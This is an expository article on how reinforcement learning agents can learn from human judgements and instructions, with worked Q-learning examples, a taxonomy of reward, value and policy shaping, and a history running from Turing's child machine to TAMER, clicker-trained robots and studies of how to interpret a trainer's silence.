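# Human evaluative feedback and direct policy specification in reinforcement learning

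## How a reinforcement learning agent learns, and where human advice can enter

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program or robot, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. The reward is a number, and normally a designer writes the rule that produces it. A person watching the agent, the trainer, may also judge what it has just done ("good", "wrong") or tell it what to do. The designer must decide how the learning algorithm should use these messages. For judgements, the main disagreement is whether to add them to the reward the agent tries to collect or use them to shape its policy, as evidence of how the trainer wants it to behave.

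### States, rewards and policies

Reinforcement learning is usually modeled as a Markov decision process. A *state* s describes the agent's situation fully enough that knowing more about the past would not help predict what comes next. An *action* a is one of the choices available to the agent in that state. The *transition* function gives the probability that taking action a in state s leads to each possible next state s′. The *task reward* R(s, a) is the number the agent receives for taking action a in state s. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), whether a decision is optimal depends only on the reward signals, which a system designer has to define.

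Imagine a robot looking for its charging dock. Its state is its location, and its actions are the directions it can move. The designer has set the task reward at −1 for every move except the one that reaches the dock, which earns +10.

The agent's aim is to maximise the *return*, which is the total reward over time. In the standard form, set out by Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's main textbook, a reward counts for less the later it arrives:

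G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here γ is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 on the third move adds 8.1 to the return. With γ = 0, only the next reward counts, and the agent is called "myopic". A myopic robot would do badly at finding its dock, because every direction would have the same value, −1, until the robot was next to the dock.

A *policy*, written π, gives the probability that the agent takes each action in each state. The *action value* Q(s, a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. An agent that knew the action values of an optimal policy could act optimally by picking the action with the highest value in each state. It doesn't know them at the start, so it has to estimate them from experience.

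### One step of Q-learning

Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in 1989, makes these estimates with a single rule. After each move the agent computes

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The target, r + γ max Q(s′, a′), is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. The bracketed term is the gap between the target and the old estimate, and the learning rate α sets how much of that gap the agent closes.

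Suppose the robot comes to a junction. Turning left leads to a hall beside the dock, while turning right leads there by a detour. The robot values the right turn at 4.4 and the left turn, which it has rarely tried, at 2. It happens to turn left, receives a reward of −1, and finds itself in the hall, where its best action has an estimated value of 8. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5, the target is −1 + 0.9 × 8 = 6.2. This is 4.2 above the old value, and the robot closes half the gap, so the new value of turning left is 4.1.

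The +10 reward at the dock now affects the robot's estimates at the junction, one step back from the hall. With enough repetitions, its estimate for the left turn would reach the true value of 8, and its estimate for the right turn would settle at about 4.6. For now, the robot still rates the right turn higher, at 4.4 compared with 4.1 for the left.

Q-learning is a *value-based* method, in which the agent learns action values from the reward and derives its policy from them. It might nearly always take the highest-valued action and occasionally a random one, or it might use a softmax, which makes each action's probability proportional to e raised to its value. At the junction, a softmax gives 43% for left and 57% for right. *Policy-gradient* methods adjust the policy's own parameters without using action values. After an episode, the agent changes these parameters so that actions followed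 by a high return become more likely. *Actor-critic* methods learn both a policy and a value estimate. The critic estimates the return from each state, and when an action turns out better than the critic predicted, the actor, which holds the policy, makes that action more likely.

### Judgements, instructions and demonstrations

All these learners have to explore because a reward indicates how good the chosen action was, but not whether a better one existed. A robot that has only ever turned right cannot discover from its rewards that left is shorter. Sutton and Barto call this kind of feedback purely evaluative, and contrast it with purely instructive feedback, which indicates the correct action regardless of what the agent did.

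The same distinction applies to what people communicate to agents. *Reinforcement Learning With Human Advice* (Najar and Chetouani, 2021), a survey of methods for teaching such agents, defines advice as anything a trainer can communicate without executing the task. This excludes demonstration, in which the trainer does the task, for instance by steering the robot with a joystick. Evaluative feedback is advice that judges an action after the agent has taken it. It can be a number between −1 and 1, a "correct" or "wrong", a "Bravo!", or a ranking of several recorded attempts. An instruction is advice that names an action. It may apply to the present moment ("turn left") or be a rule given in advance ("if you are at the junction, turn left").

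Some human advice falls between evaluative feedback and direct policy specification. Corrective feedback arrives after the action, as evaluative feedback does, but also specifies what the agent should have done. Guidance, in the narrow sense, limits the agent's choice to a few actions without picking one.

The two main forms of advice are judgements and instructions. A designer needs little more than two buttons to collect judgements, but the agent must find the right action by trial and error before anyone can approve it. Najar and Chetouani point out that the agent can stop exploring a state once the right action there has been approved. Instructions remove most of this search but take more engineering, because someone has to map words or gestures onto the agent's actions.

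Terms for human advice vary between papers. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) classifies demonstrations and corrections as instructional feedback. *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems* (2025), a survey of agents built on language models, classifies instructions, critiques and demonstrations as guidance.

### Four places where advice can enter

A value-based agent learns action values from rewards, derives a policy from those values, and uses the policy to make decisions. Najar and Chetouani sort methods for using advice by the stage where the advice enters, and call the four options reward shaping, value shaping, policy shaping and decision biasing.

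The junction example shows how much the choice matters. The robot has just turned left and the trainer says "good", which the designer codes as +1. Without the trainer, the robot would value left at 4.1 and right at 4.4.

**The reward.** In reward shaping, the agent adds the human signal Rʰ to the task reward and learns from the sum:

R′ = R + Rʰ

With the praise added, the reward for the left turn becomes −1 + 1 = 0, the target becomes 7.2, and the updated value is 4.6 instead of 4.1. Left now has the highest value at the junction, where the best would otherwise have been 4.4. As a result, the next time the robot updates the move that brings it to the junction, that move gains an extra 0.09 (with the same α and γ). The agent treats praise like any other reward, so it also learns to value moves that lead to praise.

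**The action values.** Value shaping puts the feedback on top of the value, without sending it through the reward:

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) + βĤ(s, a)

Ĥ(s, a) is a learned prediction of the feedback the trainer would give, and β is a weight. If both are 1 for the left turn, its value goes from 4.1 to 5.1. The "good" now counts as a judgement of the turn's overall worth, whereas reward shaping would have treated it as one reward among many. *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning* (Knox and Stone, 2010) tested this formula among eight ways of using the same feedback model. In that version, the agent uses the raised value for every purpose, including its updates, so some of the praise still spreads to earlier states. An agent that learns from feedback alone can avoid this by setting γ = 0, which makes the judgement the entire target. Najar and Chetouani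 trace this method to work by Dorigo and Colombetti in 1994.

**The policy.** Policy shaping changes how the agent chooses and leaves its values as they were. One of Knox and Stone's methods computes the same sum, Q + βĤ, but only at the moment of choice. The robot turns left, because 5.1 beats 4.4, while the stored value stays at 4.1 and nothing leaks back. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping* (2013), do without the conversion into reward or value altogether. They treat "right" and "wrong" as labels on actions, work out which policy the labels point to, and multiply that policy by the one the agent has learned from the task reward:

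π ∝ π_R × π_F

If only one of the two turns is correct and this trainer's labels are right 80% of the time, a single "good" for turning left makes π_F 80% left and 20% right. Multiplying this by the softmax policy of 43% left and 57% right, then rescaling so the probabilities add up to one, gives a 75% chance of turning left. In an actor-critic agent, the designer can more simply add the feedback directly to the actor's preference for the move.

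**The single decision.** Decision biasing touches nothing inside the agent. It alters only the action that the agent is about to carry out:

a ← k·aᴱ + (1 − k)·aˢ

Here aᴱ is the agent's own choice, aˢ is the trainer's, and k sets how the two are mixed. The formula suits actions that are quantities, such as a steering angle. Choices of direction at a junction can't be blended, so k = 0 and the trainer's choice replaces the agent's.

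A "good" has no obvious use at this point, since the turn it refers to is already over. Najar and Chetouani's table of methods accordingly lists only guidance and instructions under decision biasing, and no judgements. A designer could still read "good" as "do the same next time". The robot would then turn left again on its next visit, receive its usual −1, and update the value of the turn from 4.1 to 5.15. The trainer's "good" would only prompt the repeated turn, and the robot would come to prefer left because of what it experienced on the way.

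The meanings of these names vary between papers. *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance* (2025) uses the same four-way division but applies "policy shaping" both to the whole family and to one of its members. "Reward shaping" is also the older name for any extra reward a designer adds to speed up learning, whether or not a human trainer is involved.

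### Reward or policy

The form of human advice does not determine where it enters the learning process. In 1992, Clouse and Utgoff used instructions as reward by reinforcing the actions the trainer proposed, while Griffith and colleagues fed judgements into the policy. A designer who has decided to collect judgements therefore still has to decide how the agent should interpret them, for example as reward or as information about the policy.

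Sutton and Barto's textbook gives one reason not to put the trainer's feedback in the reward, which is that the reward should communicate what the agent is to achieve, not how to achieve it. In their example, a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces might learn to capture pieces and lose the game. In a footnote, they suggest that the initial policy or the initial value function is a better place for knowledge about how to achieve the goal. The trainer's "good" at the junction seems to be this kind of knowledge. The goal is to reach the dock, and the trainer approves of turning left because the trainer can see that it leads there.

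Knox and Stone also compare the quality of the two signals. They call the task reward "poor yet flawless" because it carries little information, often late, but cannot be wrong, since it defines success. Human feedback is rich because it already takes an action's long-term effects into account, but trainers make mistakes and get bored. If the designer adds human feedback to the task reward, the trainer's errors become part of the definition of success unless the weight of the feedback fades with time.

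This argument is weaker when there is no task reward to protect. Often nobody has managed to write one, so the trainer's judgements are the only evidence of what counts as success. Treating them as the reward is practical because every standard algorithm can then run unchanged. But it also assumes that adding up the trainer's praise gives a meaningful total, which is an empirical question.

The alternative is *direct policy specification*, a term with a weak and a strong sense that are easy to confuse. In the weak sense, the trainer only judges what the agent does, and the agent infers from the judgements which policy the trainer has in mind. Griffith and colleagues use this sense when they call feedback "direct policy labels". The labels are direct because they bypass the reward, but the agent still has to try an action before it can receive a label for it. In the strong sense, the trainer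 states the policy, for example "at the junction, turn left." The agent no longer has to guess what the trainer wants there, but it does have to connect the words to one of its own actions. If the trainer says only "left", without the condition, the agent also has to work out where else the instruction applies.

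## Why early researchers asked people to judge rather than instruct

If the robot at the junction could understand "turn left", it would not have to try both ways. Some researchers built systems that took instructions long before Knox and Stone began training agents with judgements. Others asked for judgements because machines could not easily use instructions, and because these researchers wanted help from people who could not program, could not perform the task or could not explain what had gone wrong.

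### Turing's child machine

In a 1948 report, Alan Turing described a machine that learned from pleasure and pain signals. When the machine reached a situation for which it had no action, it chose one at random and recorded the choice tentatively. A pain signal cancelled all the tentative entries, and a pleasure signal made them permanent. Andrew Barto quotes the design in a 2019 history of reinforcement learning.

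Two years later, Turing proposed writing a simple program that resembled a child's mind and then educating it. Events just before a punishment would become less likely to recur, and those just before a reward would become more likely to. He had already taught one such "child machine" a few things, though he thought his teaching method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success.

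Turing did not expect reward and punishment to be enough. He argued that if a pupil has no other link to its teacher, the amount of information it receives cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. He imagined a child discovering the text of a poem by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess. He therefore wanted a second, "unemotional" channel through which the teacher could give orders in a symbolic language, and he expected this to greatly reduce the number of rewards and punishments needed.

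Few people took up the first half of this plan. According to Barto, trial-and-error learning mostly disappeared from machine learning research, partly because researchers confused it with error correction, in which the learner compares its output with the right answer. Widrow, Gupta and Maitra separated the two in 1973, in what Barto calls an "isolated foray". They called trial-and-error learning "learning with a critic" and error correction "learning with a teacher". A critic need not know the right answer. Barto compares it to a film critic who dislikes a film without knowing how it could have been better.

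### What a "wrong" leaves out

A short calculation shows how much a judged agent loses by not hearing the right answer. Suppose it has k actions in some state, only one of them is correct, and the trainer never makes a mistake. The agent tries the actions in random order and doesn't repeat any that the trainer has called wrong. The correct action is equally likely to come first, second or last, so the average number of tries, including the successful one, is

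(1 + 2 + … + k) / k = (k + 1) / 2

That is 1.5 tries with two actions, 5.5 with ten and 50.5 with a hundred. An agent that understands an instruction needs one try, however many actions it has.

Judgements often convey less information than Turing's limit allows. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, and only when both answers are equally likely. An instruction that picks one of 16 equally likely actions carries four bits. A player in a game of Twenty Questions could find the same action with four answers by halving the possibilities each time, but an agent that has to try actions one by one can't do this. If its first try is judged wrong, that rules out only one action and gives the agent about 0.09 bits. On average, it needs 8.5 tries to find the right action.

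The loss is far greater if the trainer judges only complete attempts. Five moves with four options each make 1,024 possible sequences. If only one is correct, the agent needs 512.5 attempts on average to find it. If the trainer judges every move and the agent can retry it immediately, the agent needs 12.5 moves on average.

Real tasks are often easier than this, because more than one action will do. Knox, Fasel and Stone observed in *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents* (2009) that trainers usually have a set of policies they consider good enough. If g of the k actions are acceptable, the average number of tries falls to (k + 1)/(g + 1). For example, if three of ten actions are acceptable, the average is 2.75.

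### What roboticists borrowed from animal trainers

Animal trainers can't avoid this drawback, because a dog doesn't know what "spin" means until someone teaches it. They handle it by *shaping*, a term the psychologist B. F. Skinner introduced in print in 1951. The trainer first rewards rough approximations of the behaviour, then only closer and closer ones.

Dorigo and Colombetti (1994), in *Robot shaping*, used reinforcement learning to shape simulated and real robots towards a behaviour chosen in advance. They avoided programming the behaviour explicitly, as Shalizi noted in *Crawling Towards the Light*, a review of their 1998 book. A human trainer did not supply the judgements. In *Incremental Robot Shaping*, a later paper by Urzelai, Floreano, Dorigo and Colombetti, the evaluations came from a "Reinforcement Program". Evaluation was attractive because a single number is easier to produce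 than the correct action for every step. This advantage applies even when the trainer is software, so it is little evidence of whether people make good judges.

Another group drew more heavily on animal psychology. *Shaping robot behavior using principles from instrumental conditioning* (1997) describes a mobile robot that learned several tasks from the same innate behaviours as a trainer gave it carefully timed reinforcement.

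Human judgement is central to *clicker training*. An animal first learns that the sound of a clicker means a treat is coming, and the trainer then clicks to mark exactly which movement was right. *Interactive Training for Synthetic Characters* applied the technique to an animated character in 2000. In 2002, Kaplan, Oudeyer and colleagues used it with AIBO, Sony's four-legged robot, and Blumberg and colleagues used it with a simulated dog.

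*Training of autonomous robots*, a patent on the AIBO method, explains why simpler techniques didn't work well. The inventors first built a prototype that performed behaviours at random while the trainer waited for the right one. When the robot happened to sit, the trainer said "sit". This worked badly once there were many behaviours to name, because the trainer had to wait too long for each one, which is the search problem in the calculation above.

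Their solution used two kinds of praise. When the robot heard "good", it narrowed its search to behaviours close to the one it had just performed. Someone first had to define which behaviours counted as close, for instance by listing the body parts involved and the robot's starting position. A pat on the head or the word "Bravo" meant that the robot had performed the behaviour the trainer wanted, and it stored that behaviour together with a command that the trainer then spoke. The judgements therefore also taught the robot an instruction, since the trainer could afterwards use the command to request the behaviour.

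Knox and Stone later pointed out that neither 2002 system had an explicit measure of performance. The systems showed that a person could teach tricks this way, but not how much time the method saved.

### Why instructions were harder to use

Researchers pursued the second half of Turing's plan separately. In 1959 John McCarthy described an "Advice Taker", a program that would learn by being told. Najar and Chetouani credit Hayes-Roth and colleagues with the first working advice-taking system, a 1981 card-playing program that accepted concepts, rules and rules of thumb. Reinforcement learners began to take instructions in the 1990s. Maclin and Shavlik's 1996 system, for example, accepted if-then rules.

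Hayes-Roth's group also set out a general procedure for taking advice, which Najar and Chetouani summarise in five steps. The system receives the advice, converts it into an internal representation, turns that into a form it can act on, adds the result to its knowledge base, and evaluates the advice.

The second and third steps caused much of the trouble. Before a robot can follow the rule "if you are at the junction, turn left", a program has to parse the sentence, or the trainer has to write it in a formal language. Someone who knows the robot's sensors must then define "junction" by their readings, perhaps as open space on both sides, and link "turn left" to a motor command. Vaguer advice takes more work. A card-playing program that accepts "avoid taking points" still needs a way to decide which card to play.

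In practice, this meant the trainer had to be a programmer. The card player's advice was written in LISP, a programming language. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, complained that many systems still required a scripting or programming language. Kuhlmann and colleagues had built an interface for ordinary English in 2004, but it covered a single domain and needed hand-labelled training sentences. Even after a system had interpreted the advice, it was unclear how best to build the advice into an agent that would keep learning from experience.

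These objections to general rules have less force against instructions for the present moment. A person can instruct a robot that moves in four directions with four buttons, or judge it with two, and neither method needs a parser. The advantage of judging grows with the number of actions, because two buttons are still enough when the robot has twenty joints. But "bad" also conveys less as the number of actions grows, because it leaves more alternatives open.

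### How well the motives hold up

The most practical motive was to reduce the number of trials an agent needed. In checkers, for example, the reward is zero until the game ends. Because basic Q-learning passes a reward back only one move per game, an agent that makes 40 moves a game needs at least 40 games before a win affects the estimated value of its opening move. A human trainer can mark a move as bad immediately, even if it loses no pieces.

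Faster computers shorten this wait in a simulation, but they don't help much in the physical world. Knox and colleagues point out that a robot that acts ten times a second needs about 17 minutes to collect ten thousand samples, however fast its processor is. A robotic car can't attempt a mountain road a thousand times. Caironi and Dorigo (1997) had already experimented with adding a trainer's immediate judgements to Q-learning's delayed rewards, expecting the agent to learn much faster.

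Knox and colleagues' Tetris results show both the benefit and the limits of learning from human judgment. They trained agents with TAMER, which learns to predict the trainer's approval and picks the action with the highest prediction. By their third game, these agents cleared an average of 66 lines per game. Of four autonomous learners, one cleared 5 lines by then and the other three were still playing at random. But the TAMER agents peaked at 66 lines, while the three learners that had been playing at random eventually reached 3,183, 348,895 and 586,103 lines, after 1,500 to 5,000 games.

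The comparison is rough, because the autonomous results come from separate work done between 1996 and 2006, and it doesn't count the trainer's time. Still, the differences are large enough to support the claim about speed for tasks where trials are hard to run. Tetris trials take very little effort to run, so a designer who cared about the final score would have done better to let the computer learn by playing on its own.

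The second motive was that reward functions are hard to write. Experiments with Tetris can't test this, because any programmer can write a reward that counts cleared lines. *Training a Robot via Human Feedback* (2013) provides more relevant evidence. Knox and colleagues used TAMER to teach a physical robot different behaviours, changing only the trainer's rewards and how the trainer interacted with the robot's surroundings. They described this as the first successful teaching of a robot purely by free-form human reward. The result suggests that judgements can replace a written reward function, at least for behaviours that a person can recognise on sight.

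Judging was also supposed to let people without technical training teach agents. Knox and Stone found that lay users could train agents this way in two domains. However, they compared these agents with autonomous learners, so their experiments don't show whether lay people teach better by judging than they would with a simple set of instruction buttons.

Knox and Stone add that people can judge tasks they can't perform, such as flying a simulated helicopter or controlling a robot with too many joints for a joystick. This is a good argument against relying on demonstrations but a weaker one against instructions, because a person who can't fly a helicopter may still be able to say "higher". They also observe that a trainer sometimes knows that the agent did badly but can't determine why. This is a better argument against relying on instructions, because such a trainer can judge the agent's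 behavior but can't say how to improve it.

This last motive partly conflicts with the first, because to save trials the trainer has to foresee where a move leads, which takes some expertise. A novice at checkers may know only that the agent lost, and that judgment gives the agent no more information than the task reward does. Judging helps most when the trainer knows more than a novice but not enough to instruct, as with a player who can see that a move will lose a piece but couldn't name a better one.

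## How judgements were collected, turned into numbers and checked

Hayes-Roth's group devised its five steps, from receiving advice to evaluating it, for advice given as rules, but a system learning from a trainer's "good" needs them too. Receiving a key press is easy, but it is harder to decide what it means when nobody presses a key, or which action a late press refers to.

### Receiving the judgement

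Most trainers used a keyboard. In Knox and Stone's 2009 experiments, trainers watched the agent on a screen and pressed one key to approve and another to disapprove. They knew nothing about how the agent learned, and on each task at least a quarter of them could not program.

A keyboard is less convenient when the trainer is also busy with the task. In *Simultaneous Control and Human Feedback in the Training of a Robotic Agent*, Mathewson and Pilarski (2016) had one person control a robot's arm and judge it at the same time. The person controlled the arm through an armband that picked up muscle signals, as some artificial limbs do, and pressed one of two keys to give a reward of +1 or −0.5. The researchers warned that doing both at once is not intuitive and may take a lot of mental effort.

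Other channels need a classifier between the trainer and the agent. Najar and Chetouani describe systems that take judgements from gestures, speech and electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity. In 2007, Kim and Scassellati trained a classifier to tell approval from disapproval by tone of voice. These channels free the trainer's hands, but when the classifier makes a mistake, the agent gets the wrong judgement even if the trainer was right.

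People also reveal judgements without meaning to. AIhub's *Interview with Kate Candon* (2025), a human-robot interaction researcher, describes an online study that recorded people's faces while they played a game with a robot. From facial reactions, gaze and head orientation alone, her team could predict "decently well" which behaviours the players preferred. Giving this feedback takes no effort from the trainer, but a frown may have nothing to do with the robot.

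Researchers also choose between live feedback and feedback on recordings. For *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (2015), Cederborg, Grover and colleagues showed 26 people five-minute videos of Pac-Man games that the experimenters had played. Pac-Man paused after each move so that the viewer could press "c" for correct or "b" for bad. Everyone judged the same moves, so the researchers could compare the quality of the judgements. Live training doesn't allow this comparison, since each trainer's feedback changes what the agent does next. But a live trainer sees the agent's current mistakes, which a recording may not contain.

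The first of the five steps also allows the system to request advice. In *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2025) built an agent that reviews each episode and requests judgements only on the moves with the highest uncertainty.

### Choosing a code for "good"

Recording feedback as any number between −1 and 1 assumes that the strength of the trainer's approval is informative and that its meaning stays the same throughout the session. Knox and Stone (2008), in *TAMER*, doubted the second assumption because trainers expect more of the agent as it improves, so a move that earned praise early on may earn none later. They concluded that the agent's model of the trainer should give more weight to recent feedback.

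When the trainer has two buttons, the designer decides how much each judgement counts, and this can change what the agent learns. If the buttons are worth +1 and −1, an action needs approval more than half the time to average above zero. With Mathewson and Pilarski's values of +1 and −0.5, that threshold falls to a third. An action that the trainer disapproves of three times out of five would then average +0.1, and an agent that starts all its estimates at zero would prefer it to an untried action.

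Praise alone, as in the AIBO experiments, is the simplest form of feedback for the trainer to give. But the agent can't distinguish a wrong move from one that nobody was watching unless the designer adds a rule for interpreting silence.

*Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2015) treats each judgement as evidence of whether an action is correct, with some probability ε that the judgement is wrong. Judgements don't measure how good an action is, so a second "good" on a later occasion only makes the action more likely to be the correct one. The researchers deliberately ignored repeated presses after the same move, which might only show that the trainer was frustrated. Their algorithm used only the last signal after each move, so a trainer who hit the wrong key could correct the mistake by pressing the other one, whereas adding the two presses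 together would have cancelled them out.

In their first online study, volunteers taught a cartoon dog to run towards a rat that could appear at 12 points around the screen. The agent that treated feedback as labels learned a fully correct policy in 53% of sessions, compared with 17% and 19% for two agents that averaged numerical rewards. The result supports using labels but doesn't isolate their effect, because the numerical agents also added up repeated presses.

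Some codes carry more information than approval or disapproval. *CueLearner* (2025) uses multiple-choice feedback that indicates how to improve an action. For a steering robot, the choices might be "further left" and "further right". The trainer can tell the agent which way to adjust without knowing the best steering angle.

### What silence means

Participants in Cederborg and colleagues' study gave no judgement 30% of the time on average, even when Pac-Man waited for them. Any scheme for turning judgements into numbers therefore needs a rule for handling missing ones.

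Knox and Stone's agents ignore a trainer's silence. The trainer may have looked away, or may have stopped giving feedback because the agent is doing well. Cobot, an earlier chat-room agent, treated silence as a reward of zero. If an agent averages its rewards, this dilutes earlier praise. An action that earns one +1 and then nine silences has a value of 0.1.

Loftin and colleagues treat silence as a message whose meaning depends on the trainer's habits. In their model, a trainer stays silent with probability μ₊ after an action that seems correct and μ₋ after one that seems wrong. Many dog trainers give treats for good behaviour and rarely punish, so they would have a low μ₊ and a high μ₋. Suppose these are 0.1 and 0.9, and the trainer misjudges 10% of actions. Then:

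P(silence | correct) = 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18

P(silence | wrong) = 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82

If the agent starts with a 50% probability that its action was correct, silence lowers this to 18%. An explicit "bad" would lower it to 10%, so silence from this trainer is nearly as informative. For a trainer with the opposite habits, who punishes often and rarely praises, silence would raise the probability to 82%. If μ₊ and μ₋ are equal, silence leaves the probability unchanged.

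An agent that assumes the wrong habits will therefore misinterpret every silence. To avoid this, Loftin and colleagues' second algorithm estimates the trainer's habits during the session. Once explicit feedback has shown which action is correct in some situations, the agent can calculate how often the trainer stayed silent after correct and incorrect actions in those situations. In the second online study, this made little difference until the agent had learned three-quarters of the policy. The agent then reached a fully correct policy in significantly fewer steps than the version that ignored silence.

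Cederborg and colleagues tried different readings of silence on the same set of judgements. Their agent did better when it took silence as approval, even when the trainers had been told that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it could have done better. The result may have more to do with the videos than with what the trainers meant by silence. The videos showed the experimenters playing reasonably well, and an agent that counted every recorded move as "good" also did better than one that counted every move as "bad". Taking silence as approval might have made the agent worse if the recordings had shown a clumsier player.

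### Signals with no fixed meaning

In the methods described so far, the designer decides in advance which signal means "good". Najar and Chetouani point out that this takes programming skill for each new task and prevents trainers from choosing their own signals. Alternatively, the system can learn what the signals mean. One way is to train it on labelled examples, as with Kim and Scassellati's classifier, but someone has to label them.

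Grizou and colleagues avoided labels by giving a robot a list of possible tasks and the ability to plan for each one. They used this method for spoken feedback and later for EEG signals. Suppose the robot is in a corridor with its dock at either the left or the right end, and the trainer says "bip" when it moves left and "bop" when it moves right. "Bip" means "good" if the dock is on the left and "bad" if it is on the right. Both explanations fit, so the robot needs to try an action that would be wrong in either case, such as driving into a side wall. If the trainer then says "bop", the robot can infer that "bop" means "bad" and that the dock is on the left. The method works only if the real task is on the list.

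In *Interactively Shaping Robot Behaviour with Unlabeled Human Instructions* (Najar, Sigaud and Chetouani, 2020), the robot recognises gestures as instructions but cannot yet interpret them. It learns the task from a reward function, from "correct" and "wrong" judgements, or from both. Whenever it learns that an action is good in a state where it has seen a certain gesture, it strengthens the link between that gesture and the action. For example, after learning to turn left at several junctions where the trainer made the same gesture, it can guess what that gesture means at a new junction.

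The gestures sped up learning and reduced the number of signals the trainer had to give, both in simulation and on a real robot. The robot still had to learn from a signal with a fixed meaning, either a reward or a judgement.

### Which action the judgement refers to

Making a judgement usable mostly means finding the action that the trainer had in mind, which is a form of *credit assignment*.

Matching a judgement to the right move is simple in slow tasks. Knox and Stone's Tetris agent placed less than one piece per second, so they could assume a fixed delay in their 2008 algorithm. The trainer saw a move during one time step and judged it during the next. The only drawback was that the agent might repeat a bad move once before the judgement arrived.

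In Mountain Car, another of their test tasks, a simulated car has to rock back and forth between two hills to gain enough speed to climb out. It acts about every 150 milliseconds, faster than a person can react. Knox and Stone therefore spread each signal over several recent actions. They chose a probability density f(x) for the trainer's delay, where x is the time between the action and the signal. The credit for a step that lasted from b to a seconds before the signal is the area under f between those times:

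c = ∫ₐᵇ f(x) dx

They assumed that nobody responds in under 0.2 seconds. For Mountain Car, they made every delay from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds equally likely, so the density is 1/0.4 = 2.5 per second. If the signal arrives just as a step ends, the last four steps receive the following credit:

| Time before the signal | Overlap with the 200–600 ms window | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| 0–150 ms | none | 0 |
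| 150–300 ms | 100 ms | 0.25 |
| 300–450 ms | 150 ms | 0.375 |
| 450–600 ms | 150 ms | 0.375 |

The credits add up to 1, and they shift if the signal arrives partway through a step. For example, if it arrives 50 milliseconds into a step, the credits are 0, 0, 0.375, 0.375 and 0.25, starting with the current step and going back.

The agent then updates its model once. It averages the features of these steps, weighted by credit, predicts the feedback for that average, and uses the error to adjust the model. Suppose each step has one feature that the others lack. The trainer's signal is +1, the model predicted 0.2, and the learning rate is 0.1. The error is 0.8, so the feature weights for the two oldest steps each rise by 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.03. The weight for the next step rises by 0.02, and the weight for the latest step stays the same.

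Knox and Stone assume that each signal refers to only one action, so most of each signal's credit goes to the wrong steps. Over many signals, these errors should partly cancel out if the neighbouring actions vary. The fixed window is a bigger concern, because an action taken more than 0.6 seconds before the signal gets no credit at all. Knox and Stone cite a study by Hockley in which reaction times grew as people searched more complex displays. They also show a gamma distribution, whose long tail would still give an action some credit when the response is slow.

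Mathewson and Pilarski used *eligibility traces*, a standard tool for assigning credit in reinforcement learning. The agent keeps a fading record of recent states and actions, and each reward changes the estimates for them in proportion to how much of their record remains. This suits rewards that the environment delivers immediately, but with a human trainer and a fast robot, the largest share of the credit can go to actions the trainer has not yet reacted to.

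### Combining judgements with what the agent knows

The designer must decide where judgements enter the learning process. The designer must also decide whether the agent uses each judgement once (*model-free*, in Najar and Chetouani's terms) or builds a model of the trainer (*model-based*).

Most of Knox and Stone's Tetris trainers stopped giving feedback after the fifth game because they thought the agent could not get any better. The agent could still use its feedback model Ĥ to play as before. If it had instead added their feedback directly to its reward, the reward would no longer have included their praise once they stopped, and continued learning would have gradually erased the praise's effect on the action values.

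*Automated Advice Taking*, a set of university lecture notes, warns that new advice can contradict what a system already knows. Contradictory judgements do less damage than contradictory rules, which may leave a program unable to act, because a "good" and a "bad" for the same action roughly cancel out. But the agent still can't tell whether the trainer made a mistake or changed their mind.

### Checking what the judgements are worth

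Knox and Stone considered it impractical, if not impossible, to measure directly how well an agent satisfied its trainer, so they scored the agent on a task reward that it had never received. The trainers knew this reward and tried to train the agent to maximize it.

Scoring a trained agent by task reward tests the trainer and the learning algorithm together, so a poor score doesn't show which of them failed. When the Tetris agents levelled off, Knox and Stone suspected the algorithm's fixed step size, and possibly its simple model, more than the trainers. The check also requires a task reward, which is missing in many cases where human judgement would be most useful.

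A task reward can also leave out things that people care about. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared pairs of clips of an agent's behaviour, with the total task reward shown above each clip. In some comparisons, most preferred the clip with the lower total because the other looked clumsy or indirect. An agent that learned this preference would earn a lower task reward even though it did what people wanted.

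*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) taught participants the true reward function before asking which of two paths they preferred, which let the researchers check the answers against a known standard. The researchers then tested whether training people or rewording the question would bring the answers closer to the rule that the learning algorithm assumes.

A simulated trainer is a program that has access to the task reward and can supply judgements with any error rate the researcher chooses. *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a common design for comparing clips, in which the program usually picks the clip with the higher total reward but is less consistent when the totals are close. It can also give more weight to recent rewards, to imitate short-sightedness, and reverse some answers at random. When the totals differ by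 1, a program with a typical setting (β = 1) picks the better clip 73% of the time, or 68% if it also reverses one answer in ten. *PB^2* (2025) adds inconsistency only when two clips are similar, on the grounds that people find those hardest to judge.

Such tests show how much error of a given kind an algorithm can tolerate, but not how people behave, because the researcher programmed the behaviour. *Dynamic Policy Fusion for User Alignment Without Re-Interaction* (2024), which relied on simulated feedback, acknowledges that real people would tire and that the attempts they had just seen might affect the scores they gave.

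Human errors also tend to repeat, as Cederborg and colleagues note. Suppose a move is equally likely to be good or bad, and a trainer who is right 70% of the time calls it "good" three times. The chance that it is good is 93% if the three judgements are independent, but only 70% if the trainer is repeating one belief.

A simulated trainer can also teach less well than a person. Cederborg and colleagues built one from a policy that always won at Pac-Man, and expected it to teach better than their volunteers. On the harder board, the agent averaged 354 points without a teacher, 372 with the simulated trainer and 413 with human feedback. The simulated trainer had marked good moves as wrong because they did not match its one winning policy, while people could recognise several ways to win.

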